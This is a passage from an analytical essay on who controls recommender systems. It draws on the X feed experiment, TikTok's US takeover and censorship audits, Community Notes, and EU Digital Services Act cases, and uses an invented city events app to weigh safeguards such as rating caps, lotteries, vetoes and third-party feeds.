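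Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence from a good score can be. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an even chance that the events app is aligned. An aligned app would get a good score 95 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one would still get it 80 per cent of the time because the office tunes the app to that score. A good score then raises the outsider's confidence from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. If the score came instead from a test that the office neither chose nor tuned for, which an aligned app would still pass 95 per cent of the time but a misaligned one only 20 per cent, confidence would rise to 83 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but passing any test is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned system would probably pass too. A bad score on the office's own measure would be much more informative than a good one, cutting confidence to 20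 per cent.

Most commercial operators can choose their recommender's aims themselves. Burke and colleagues assume that the operator of an existing recommender has already defined its metrics and optimised the system to meet them. Those aims can include making money. They found a note at the bottom of a Spotify page saying that the company prioritises listeners' satisfaction, but that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can earn money from it, may sometimes influence recommendations. They say such openness is rare. A public broadcaster has less freedom because its duties are set from outside.

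The second premise is false when an operator keeps a survey out of the ranking formula, as YouTube did with its question about the whole homepage. The survey can still become a target indirectly. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a list, collects 2,500 answers on each, and true satisfaction is 50 per cent for all of them. The highest score will be nearly 52 per cent on average, through luck alone. If the team launches that version and reports its score, it will be claiming an improvement that doesn't exist, even though no model was trained on the answers. Surveying a new group of users after the launch would reveal the mistake.

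Outsiders can sometimes make the third premise false by taking their own measurements. Researchers found weaknesses in Community Notes using the ratings and code that X publishes. Most platforms publish nothing similar for their feeds, so researchers have to recruit users and record what those users see.

### An experiment on X's feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of X's two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. One feed showed posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. In the other, X's default, an algorithm chose and ordered the posts, including some from accounts the person didn't follow. Nearly 5,000 people completed the final survey.

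The table shows results for people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% |
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 38% | 43% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% |
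| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% |

Switching the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, did not significantly change any of these outcomes. Neither switch significantly affected people's party allegiance or their hostility to the other party.

A browser extension recorded what the two feeds contained. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 27 per cent in the chronological feed to 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the total, and liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent.

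The algorithm succeeded by an engagement measure, since people who switched to it used X more and the posts it showed had far more likes. An operator that looked only at those figures would not have learned that news had largely disappeared from the feed or that some users' political opinions had shifted. This partly supports the unstated premise in the argument about scores, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would have welcomed the change on reflection, and being persuaded isn't necessarily a harm.

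The study also doesn't show that anyone at X intended a political effect. Gauthier and colleagues compared the entire algorithm with no algorithm, so they can't say which rule or weight was responsible. They cite earlier research that found the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. The effects appeared only among people who had previously used the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, who may respond differently from other users. X has also changed its algorithm since 2023.

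### If users can leave

A defender of operators could accept all this and reply that users are free to leave, so a company that serves them badly will lose them. Those losses are one measure of its performance that the company can't choose for itself. The argument has some merit, because the prospect of losing users gives any operator a reason to listen to them. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) describes "droves" of users downloading alternatives after TikTok's US business changed hands.

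But the operator can't tell from departures why people left, and departures can even raise the satisfaction rate. If 600 of an app's 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 of the dissatisfied ones delete the app, the rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent, although nobody is happier with it.

Turning off a ranking algorithm may not undo its effects either. People in the X experiment who did so generally kept following the same accounts, including ones the algorithm had led them to follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. Quitting the platform altogether may do more, as Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

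The way recommenders learn may also limit the alternatives for people who leave. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that training on behavioural data favours large companies. The system infers what an item is like, what a user wants and how well the two match from the behaviour of large numbers of people. To collect that much data, a company has to stand between users and most of what they see. More users supply more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts still more users. A few companies end up directing the attention of billions of people, and their owners can intervene in public debate more or less as they please.

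The advantage is probably greater for obscure songs than for hits. Suppose one listener in ten likes a certain song. A service that has played it to 100 people can estimate this share to within about six percentage points, and one that has played it to 10,000 people, to within about 0.6 points. Even a small service soon has enough data on a hit, but the larger service may be the only one with enough data on an obscure song to tell whether to recommend it. People with unusual tastes would then have the most to lose by moving to a smaller rival.

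Separate companies could offer rival rankings of the same platform's posts, an idea known as middleware. According to Lazar and colleagues, adoption has largely stalled because platforms won't share their behavioural data, citing competition and data-protection law. They propose recommenders built on large language models, which would judge items by reading them and ask users about their goals, so that quality would depend less on the number of users. They concede that existing platforms might add such models to their current systems. Large platforms also have an advantage besides data, because people stay where their friends are.

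The reply that users can leave is stronger for the events app. A resident can find events on posters or in a newspaper, so she loses little by deleting the app unless it has the only complete list.

### TikTok under its new owners

TikTok's change of ownership shows that many of these decisions can move from one company to another without users taking part. A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up the app's American business or see the app banned. On 22 January 2026, TikTok USDS Joint Venture announced that it had taken over much of that business. The investment firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15 per cent of the venture, ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent, and other investors hold the remaining 35.1 per cent.

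The new company said it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data and decide how to moderate content. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, online shopping and marketing. All seven directors, including TikTok's chief executive, are executives or advisers at companies, so users and creators have no seat of their own. Oracle, which hosts the algorithm and helps review its code, is also one of the largest shareholders.

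ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. Markey (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter four months after the deal that the company had disclosed little about how this arrangement works. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep supervising it, and whether the retraining would cover the whole recommendation system or only parts. He also cited a Justice Department official's statement that the code has about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years.

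A commitment to retrain the system is weaker than it sounds. If TikTok's system follows the basic design described at the start, the joint venture could retrain every model on American data and still rank videos by weights that ByteDance set. The data would also reflect which videos the old system showed.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, suspect that the licence might forbid the joint venture from removing controls required by the Chinese government, or that a bias could be too deeply embedded in the algorithm for retraining to remove. They offer no evidence that such a bias exists, and they mainly demand the licence terms and access that would let researchers check.

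*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compares TikTok's privacy policies from 2024 and 2026. The older policy allowed other companies in the group remote access to user data only "as needed", and the newer one drops that limit. The change gives the operator more freedom under its policy but doesn't show that anyone has used it.

Complaints of political suppression began within days of the takeover. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that the singer Billie Eilish and many other users said their videos criticising immigration enforcement had stalled in review or received very few views. Some of those videos were about Alex Pretti, a man fatally shot in Minneapolis whom critics of an immigration operation were mourning. Other users said they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review.

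TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre, which it said had slowed uploads and made some videos show no views even when people had watched them (San Mateo Daily Journal, *TikTok faces app deletions, censorship claims and glitches*). Oracle said bad weather had caused the power cut at one of its centres (Reuters, *Oracle says data center outage causing issues faced by US TikTok users*, 2026). This would explain much of what creators saw, but both companies had an interest in an innocent explanation.

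In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven colleagues tested the censorship claim by tracking public videos. Posts on every topic they checked, including recipes and the Oscars, fell almost to zero on 25 January, when the outage began. If the new owners had targeted politics, videos about immigration raids should have been affected while recipes were not. Posts about the Minneapolis shootings recovered within about a day, and total views also began to rebound.

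That pattern fits a technical failure much better than a campaign against political videos. It doesn't rule out the removal of a few posts, or pro-Trump videos replacing critical ones on the same topic. The researchers also couldn't see private messages or individual users' feeds.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for lasting effects by recording the views of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour from 3 to 28 April 2026. Successive readings of one video are almost identical, so the half a million hourly readings are not independent evidence. When the researchers treated them as independent, the difference between the two sides' reach seemed certain, but the same method also found a "significant" difference 95 per cent of the time when they assigned accounts to sides at random.

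They therefore compared accounts by their typical views per follower. Their estimate implies that a random pro-Trump account has greater reach than a random anti-Trump one about 54 per cent of the time, with a margin of error from 33 to about 75 per cent. Ibrahim and Girmay say they have ruled out moderate as well as large suppression, but that range is consistent with a sizeable advantage for either side. Only eleven accounts had videos on immigration enforcement, too few for any conclusion about the topic behind many of the January complaints. They also have no data from before the takeover, so they can't show whether it changed anything.

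Even a clear political tilt on TikTok today wouldn't necessarily be the new owners' work. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with dummy accounts while ByteDance was in full control, and reported partisan skews in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). An earlier version, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), appeared a year before the takeover.

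The evidence so far doesn't support the claim of mass suppression, but it can't establish that the ranking is neutral either. TikTok says it hasn't changed the algorithm since the takeover, but Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders can't verify such statements. This secrecy also hurts TikTok, which had a plausible explanation for the January failures but couldn't prove it to people who distrusted its owners. In Good Authority, Guinaudeau and colleagues warn that false accusations are risky too, because a company that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to behave well.

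### The case for operator control

Some decisions belong with the operator, partly because it is legally responsible for them. Burke and colleagues give the example of a job recommender, whose operator must obey rules against discrimination in hiring whatever its users prefer. Similarly, if a majority at a workshop voted to hide a minority community's festivals, the culture office would have to refuse, because the office, rather than the residents, would have to answer to a court.

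Operators also have to defend the system against manipulation. The fans who promoted a song by placing it after rare tracks would have done even better if they had known exactly how the model worked. Burke and colleagues note that platforms may withhold information from suppliers who could use it to misrepresent their items, and that nobody yet knows how to share results with suppliers without helping them cheat. This is a good reason to keep a fraud filter secret but a poor reason to hide how often the app showed a gallery's exhibition, because the gallery would learn little from that figure about how to deceive the ranking.

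Expert judgement can supply what feedback leaves out. Lazar and colleagues point out that people may want public debate to support democracy, but no single click expresses that wish. A librarian can recommend a composer whom no resident would have known to request. The testers who felt uneasy about the flattering version of ChatGPT were right, even though users liked it. But experts have blind spots too, as when a curator gave Simon Maris's portrait a demeaning title.

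The simplest reason to let the operator decide alone is speed. If a storm is due at six o'clock and the trams are about to stop, the culture office has to take forty outdoor concerts off the list immediately, without surveying users. But urgency can weaken a check on the operator. Markey imagines ByteDance sending the joint venture a harmful change disguised as an urgent security fix. The joint venture would have to install it without reviewing the code or leave users exposed while engineers examined it. In the events app, the storm justifies keeping the concerts off the list without anyone's agreement, but only until the trams are running again.

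## Which safeguards spread control, and what do they cost?

The head of the culture office could make the invented events app favour the arena because she made all six decisions in the feedback loop. Lotteries, vetoes, public records, legal duties, rival feeds and limits on ratings each take some of those decisions away from the operator or the busiest participants. Few of these safeguards have been properly tested on a recommender, and each gives new power to somebody, such as a panel, a regulator or whoever runs the rival feed. In November 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's main feed breaks EU law, but the case had been open for more than two and a half years and still had no final decision.

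| Safeguard | Decision it moves | Who gains a say | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on ratings per person | How to weigh the answers | Occasional raters | Lost ratings and identity checks |
| Random selection and rotation | Whom to invite | People who would not have volunteered | Recruitment and lost experience |
| Minority veto | Who can stop a change | Groups that would lose a vote | Blocked changes |
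| Published code, data and change records | Who judges the result | Researchers, journalists and rivals | Privacy and easier cheating |
| Legal duties and audits | Who judges, and who can stop a change | Regulators, auditors and approved researchers | Years of procedure |
| Third-party feeds | All six, for users who switch | People who build feeds | Duplicated work |
| Community ownership | All six | Members who take part | Money and unpaid work |

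### Limits on individual influence

Suppose 100 residents rate events in the app. The 20 most active give 40 ratings each, while the other 80 give 2.5 on average and never more than 10. The active group therefore supplies 800 of the 1,000 ratings, an imbalance similar to that in Community Notes. If the office counts at most 10 ratings per person, it counts 200 from each group, and the active group's share falls from 80 to 50 per cent.

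The cap also discards 600 ratings, or 60 per cent of the total. Events that only enthusiasts attend lose the largest share of their ratings. Suppose a poetry night has five ratings, all from active residents, and the office keeps a random quarter of what those residents submit. The poetry night then has nearly a one in four chance of ending up with no ratings.

A gentler method keeps every rating but sets each person's total weight to the square root of the number of ratings they give. Someone with 40 ratings has a total weight of 6.3, and someone with two has 1.4. If half of the occasional raters gave two ratings and half gave three, the active group would again hold about half of the total weight. The poetry night would keep its five ratings, but each would count about a quarter as much as an occasional rater's.

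Both methods fail if people can open several accounts. An enthusiast with four accounts can give ten ratings from each and avoid the cap. If all twenty enthusiasts did this, their share would return to 80 per cent. Under the square-root rule, splitting 40 ratings among four accounts doubles a person's weight from 6.3 to 12.6.

A cap therefore needs some check on identity. The phone and account-age checks in Community Notes make extra accounts harder to get but don't rule them out, and the six-month wait also excludes honest newcomers. The culture office could instead mail a code to every registered address, but that would exclude people without a fixed address and let the city link residents' names to their opinions of the opera.

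The case for caps relies mostly on calculations like this one. Tests that removed the busiest raters from Community Notes show that the results would change, but not that readers would get better notes. A cap also doesn't limit a group whose members each stay under it, so it wouldn't affect a hundred choir singers who each give one survey answer.

Operators could also influence what people rate instead of how much they rate. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, Community Notes withheld helpful notes and published unhelpful ones more often when raters preferred notes that shared their bias. Both errors became less common when raters preferred notes from the other side, although the system still withheld many helpful notes. An operator could try to get this benefit by assigning notes to raters. But volunteers might ignore notes on subjects that bore them, and choosing who rates what would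 give the operator a new way to influence the outcome.

### Drawing lots and taking turns

With random selection, neither staff nor the quickest volunteers decide who is invited. The organiser usually writes to a random sample of residents, then draws the panel from those who accept, often with quotas for age, sex or district.

Suppose one resident in fifty belongs to the choral society, which could have filled ten of the 24 places at the spring workshop. A perfectly random panel would usually give it at most one seat. Even if its members were five times as likely as other residents to accept an invitation, they would make up about 9 per cent of the volunteers and get two seats on average.

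Quotas can correct some of the remaining imbalance. If the outer districts have 40 per cent of residents but only 20 of 100 volunteers, an ordinary draw would give them about five of the 24 seats. Reserving ten seats for those districts gives each outer volunteer a 50 per cent chance of selection, compared with 17.5 per cent for each inner one. The ten selected may still differ from their neighbours in ways the office didn't measure, such as having free evenings.

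The German-speaking Community of Belgium has combined lotteries with rotation since 2019. The 24 members of its permanent citizens' council serve for 18 months, and a third of them step down every six months. The council chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies, whose 25 to 50 members are selected by lottery. The regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations but can reject them.

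Meta tried random selection on a larger scale in 2022. It organised a forum with Stanford University where more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds. Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision, so the participants were only consulted. Neither case involved ranking a feed. The two cases are evidence that organisers can run such panels, but not that a panel would improve recommendations.

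Rotation makes a panel harder to capture because a lobby that wins over the current members will soon have to start again with new ones. But it also removes people just as they begin to understand the system. If the events app copied the Belgian timetable, the average panellist would have only six months' experience after each change. The engineer might have ten years' experience, and residents who don't know what a candidate filter does will probably accept the engineer's account of it. Rotation can therefore protect the panel from the choral society while making it more dependent on the operator. An independent adviser would help, but would have to be paid.

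### Minority vetoes

A vote does little to protect a group that always loses. A veto lets such a group stop a change, permanently or until someone reviews it. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, proposes a temporary veto over prompts, the written instructions that public bodies give to large language models. If the culture office used a model to write its event descriptions, one sentence in the prompt could change the tone of all 900.

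The proposed Prompt Commons is a public collection of prompts that records who wrote each one, for what purpose, and every later change. It can operate in three states:

- **Open:** any registered contributor can propose a prompt, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe material.
- **Curated:** a maintainer reviews each prompt, and every release must include enough groups and neighbourhoods.
- **Veto-enabled:** the curated rules apply, and designated organisations can also block a prompt until a review with a deadline accepts, changes or rejects it.

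Mushkani tested the idea with civil-society organisations in a large North American city. Participants wrote 443 prompts, which software paraphrased and expanded to 3,317. A language model then used different sets of prompts to answer 50 short dilemmas about streets and public spaces. Twelve people, two from each of six groups such as seniors and people with disabilities, rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable the answers were for their group.

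| Source of the prompt | Average acceptability | Variation between groups (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Single author | 4.35 | 0.86 |
| Curated collection | 4.92 | 0.44 |
| Curated collection with vetoes | 5.48 | 0.66 |

The average rating was highest with vetoes, but the groups' ratings were more even with curation alone. With only two people representing each group, neither difference is reliable, and Mushkani presents the pilot as an illustration. The share of compromise answers rose from 24 per cent with a single author's prompt to about half with prompts from the commons. More compromise might suit a public consultation better than an emergency. Mushkani lists excessive caution among the risks of vetoes.

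Mushkani also warns that well-resourced actors could capture the collection by filling it with their own views and then claiming that it represents the community. The proposed remedies are the authorship records, the minimum coverage of groups, the veto and public records of the discussions.

These remedies depend on who counts as a representative. In the veto-enabled state, organisations can block changes, so somebody has to decide which organisations qualify. If the culture office let the choral society represent "music", the society's secretary could hold up a change that most musicians wanted. Recruiting through organisations may also have affected which prompts the pilot collected. The word "wheelchair" appeared in 7.6 per cent of prompts, whereas "LGBTQ+" and "Indigenous" each appeared in no more than 1.4 per cent.

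### Published code, data and change records

Publishing a system's data and code lets outsiders judge it without relying on the operator's own figures. Nudo and colleagues could work out what Community Notes would look like without its busiest raters because X publishes the individual ratings, the history of each note's status and the code that computes status from ratings. The researchers needed the ratings to do more than run simulations, and the code to avoid guessing at the formula.

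X's release doesn't identify who wrote the posts that notes are attached to, so Nudo and colleagues could study partisanship in only about 10 per cent of the ratings.

In 2025, as Truong and colleagues noted, Meta and TikTok gave outsiders no comparable access to their own versions. That had probably changed little by 2026, when Nudo and colleagues still called Community Notes a rare example of a large fact-checking system that is both in use and open to study. Meta says it publishes about 6 per cent of proposed notes, not far below X's 8.3 per cent. Without the ratings, outsiders can't check whether the unpublished notes were inaccurate, divisive or just rated by too few people.

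Individual ratings can also reveal much about the people who gave them. Nudo and colleagues used X's public records, which identify raters only by a code, to estimate individual raters' political leanings. In a small city, a resident's list of rated events might reveal their religion or sexuality, and a neighbour might recognise whose list it is. Mushkani suggests publishing the authorship and change records but letting only authorised reviewers see sensitive text. This protects people better, but residents then have to trust the reviewers.

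For the events app, a log of changes to the survey weight might be more useful than the raw data. It would list the date of each change, the old and new values, the reason and the name of the person responsible. Residents could then see if the head of the office lowered the weight from 4 to 2. The log would cost almost nothing and expose no resident's opinions, but it wouldn't let anyone reverse her decision.

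*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a way to add that power. One of its examples is a hypothetical city recommender for civic information, in which community groups that attract little engagement may lose visibility. Designers would turn values such as fairness into numerical limits, and software would continuously check the running system against them. A breach could trigger a review or a return to an earlier version, and a governing body that includes stakeholders would have the final say on major decisions.

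In the events app, the limit might apply to the gap between the outer districts' share of events and their share of exposure. If they host 40 per cent of events but get 22 per cent of exposure, the gap is 18 points. If the limit were 15 points, exceeding it would restore the old weight.

Such a rule needs careful design because exposure varies by chance. If chance alone would breach the limit in one week out of twenty, and weeks vary independently, there is a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring two breaches in a row cuts this to about 12 per cent but delays the response by a week. Basir offers no data from a working system. The rule also leaves a great deal of power with whoever decides whether the limit is 15 points or 25.

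### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act legally requires some of these safeguards. The strictest requirements apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms.

| Article | Duty | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms must explain in their terms which criteria matter most in their recommenders and why, and what options users have to change them | Users can see part of how the operator weighs their responses |
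| 34 | Very large platforms must assess serious risks from their systems at least once a year, including risks to minors, mental health and elections | The operator must judge its system by more than its own targets |
| 35 | They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, such as changing a recommender | A regulator can object to the operator's ranking |
| 38 | They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling | Users can refuse personalised ranking |
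| 40 | They must give regulators the data needed to check compliance, and approved researchers data for studying serious risks | Outsiders can help to judge the result |

Article 27 applies to smaller platforms too, though the law exempts most small businesses. A platform can probably comply with Article 27 by naming viewing time as an important criterion without publishing its weight. Under Article 34, platforms assess themselves. Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. None of these articles gives users a vote on the ranking objective.

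Article 38 gives every user of a very large platform the option of a feed without personalisation, but few seem to take it. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios hacia* (2026) cites an unnamed Commission official who told Politico that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok users choose this feed. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that the others are satisfied. People rarely change a default, as Meta found when it tested the setting that hides likes. A feed that can't use a person's history may also be too dull to be a real alternative.

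### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission argues that these "rabbit holes" can harm users' mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially if the users are minors or vulnerable adults. The findings cover TikTok's assessment of the risks under Article 34 and its measures against them under Article 35.

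Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations* summarizes the Commission's press release more fully. The Commission believes TikTok's efforts to diversify the feed and its "not interested" button don't reduce repetition enough, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' requests to see less of something. Possible remedies include giving more weight to explicit preferences, no longer using viewing time to choose videos, making controls easier to reach and testing the algorithm regularly.

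TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can examine the Commission's file, reply in writing and offer changes. The findings are preliminary, and the final decision may differ.

If TikTok adopted the remedies under pressure from a regulator, its users would gain some of the company's control over how responses are weighed. The gain might be smaller than it looks, because few users use the controls. A feed that relied mainly on explicit preferences would have little data on everyone else, so it would have to infer their wishes from likes or from the minority who do. But it would no longer treat a person who can't look away from weight-loss videos as someone who wants more of them.

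Infobae, citing Politico, describes the case as the first in which Brussels has treated engagement-based recommendations as a breach in themselves. The European Commission had come close in February, when its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services* (2026) named the personalised recommender alongside infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. ChinaTechNews.com's *EU tells TikTok to fix ‘harmful’ For You feed, threatens fines* (2026) reports an EU official's view that the February findings concerned such features, while the November findings concerned the algorithm itself.

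By 24 November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, according to Infobae. It still had to consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

The number of fines is a poor measure of what the law achieves, because companies can settle by making binding commitments. TikTok settled a dispute over advertising transparency this way in December 2025. Two months earlier, the Commission had issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to TikTok's public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Without that access, researchers can't easily check whether a change to the feed works, so the dispute over data may matter as much as the dispute over ranking.

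The process is slow. The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, and the findings came in November 2026. An app that retrained its model weekly would have done so about 140 times in between. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, a parallel case against Meta took 31 months to produce binding commitments. Meta agreed to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and it has four months to make the changes. A click count is much easier to verify than the effect of a ranking, and the part of the Meta investigation that deals with the visibility of political content is still open.

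Australia may follow with its own law, which was still a proposal in early November 2026. ChinaTechNews.com, in a list of related stories, describes it as an "opt out" law aimed at large technology companies' algorithms. If the law would let users switch off personalised ranking, as the name suggests, the EU's experience gives reason to doubt that many would do so. Whether personalisation is on or off by default would probably matter more than whether users have the option to change it.

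### Leaving the operator's ranking

Users could also keep the platform and replace its ranking. This kind of middleware has stalled on larger platforms, but it works on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that has let outsiders build feeds since 2023. A feed builder runs a program that selects and orders posts. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky gets a list of posts from the program, then fetches and displays them. Users can subscribe to several feeds and drop any of them without losing their followers.

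Hobbyists, communities and companies run these feeds. Some collect posts about one subject, and others recommend posts to suit each reader. A feed's builder makes nearly all of the six decisions and has no duty to consult anyone. Users are still better protected than on an ordinary platform, because they can easily leave a bad feed. But Bluesky controls the app most people use to see the feeds, and it shows new users its own feeds first.

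Control can also concentrate again in the services that host the feeds. Many people who build a feed don't want to maintain a server, so they use a hosting service. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto et al., 2024) found that one such service, SkyFeed, hosted most of the network's custom feeds. A hosting service doesn't necessarily choose which posts appear, but if SkyFeed failed or changed its rules, it would affect thousands of apparently independent feeds at once.

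The events app could allow the same thing by letting the library and the jazz forum publish their own rankings of its 900 events. This would take the office little work, since the listings already exist. But if 36,000 of the app's 40,000 users stayed with the default list, they would still see the arena at the top. Venues would also have to try to place well in several rankings instead of one, which is harder for a bookshop than for an arena with a marketing department.

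Community ownership goes further because members also control the default. Suppose a residents' association takes over the app and 2,000 of the 40,000 users join. If a tenth of the members attend the annual meeting, a majority of 101 people can decide what everyone sees. That is about one user in 400, and the choral society could supply most of those votes. Voting by post or online would help, as would a rule that major changes need a vote of all users.

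A residents' association also needs members to keep doing the work. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of Community Notes volunteers still active six months after their first note fell from 63 per cent in early 2023 to 44 per cent in late 2024. Volunteers whose notes never appeared were more likely to stop. If the same happened in a residents' association, members who lost early votes would gradually stop taking part, leaving the winners to run the app.

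### Slower changes and easier obstruction

Spreading control can make a recommender hard to change. Suppose ten groups each have a veto over changes to the events app, and each objects to one proposal in ten, independently of the others. Only 35 per cent of proposals would pass. The vetoes would block some proposals to help the outer districts, leaving the old ranking in place. If the arena's promoter held a veto, it could use a safeguard meant for minorities to protect the arena, the most successful venue in the city.

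The city could require two of the ten groups to object before a proposal is blocked. Under that rule, 74 per cent of the same proposals would pass, but a small group with a grievance that nobody else shares would lose the protection its veto was meant to provide. A deadline for review, as in the Prompt Commons, keeps that protection but limits the delay. The city could also set an expiry date for every ranking weight. The weight that favours the arena would then lapse after a year unless the panel renewed it, so the promoter could no longer keep it in place just by vetoing changes.

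Spreading control can even speed up some decisions. In Mushkani's test, resolving a report of harmful output took an average of 30.5 hours in the open state and 5.6 hours with vetoes, because vetoes let designated groups take a prompt out of use at once. The 50 incidents per state were synthetic and the times followed from assumptions about the workflow, so the results show only how a veto could save time. It still makes sense to let many people halt something harmful quickly and to require wider agreement before a new version goes live.

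Speed also matters more for some decisions than for others. The Monday retraining and the removal of concerts before a storm don't need a panel. A change to the ranking objective can usually wait a month, and a longer test may reverse the first result, as it did at YouTube.

Despite these replies, a panel would still take money and staff time. If the office paid 24 panellists 50 euros an evening for four evenings a year, it would spend 4,800 euros, not counting an adviser or a room. Its only engineer would have to prepare each meeting and explain the results, perhaps instead of fixing the missing end times that keep small readings off the list. A large platform could easily afford such a panel, but it has more to lose from giving one a veto.
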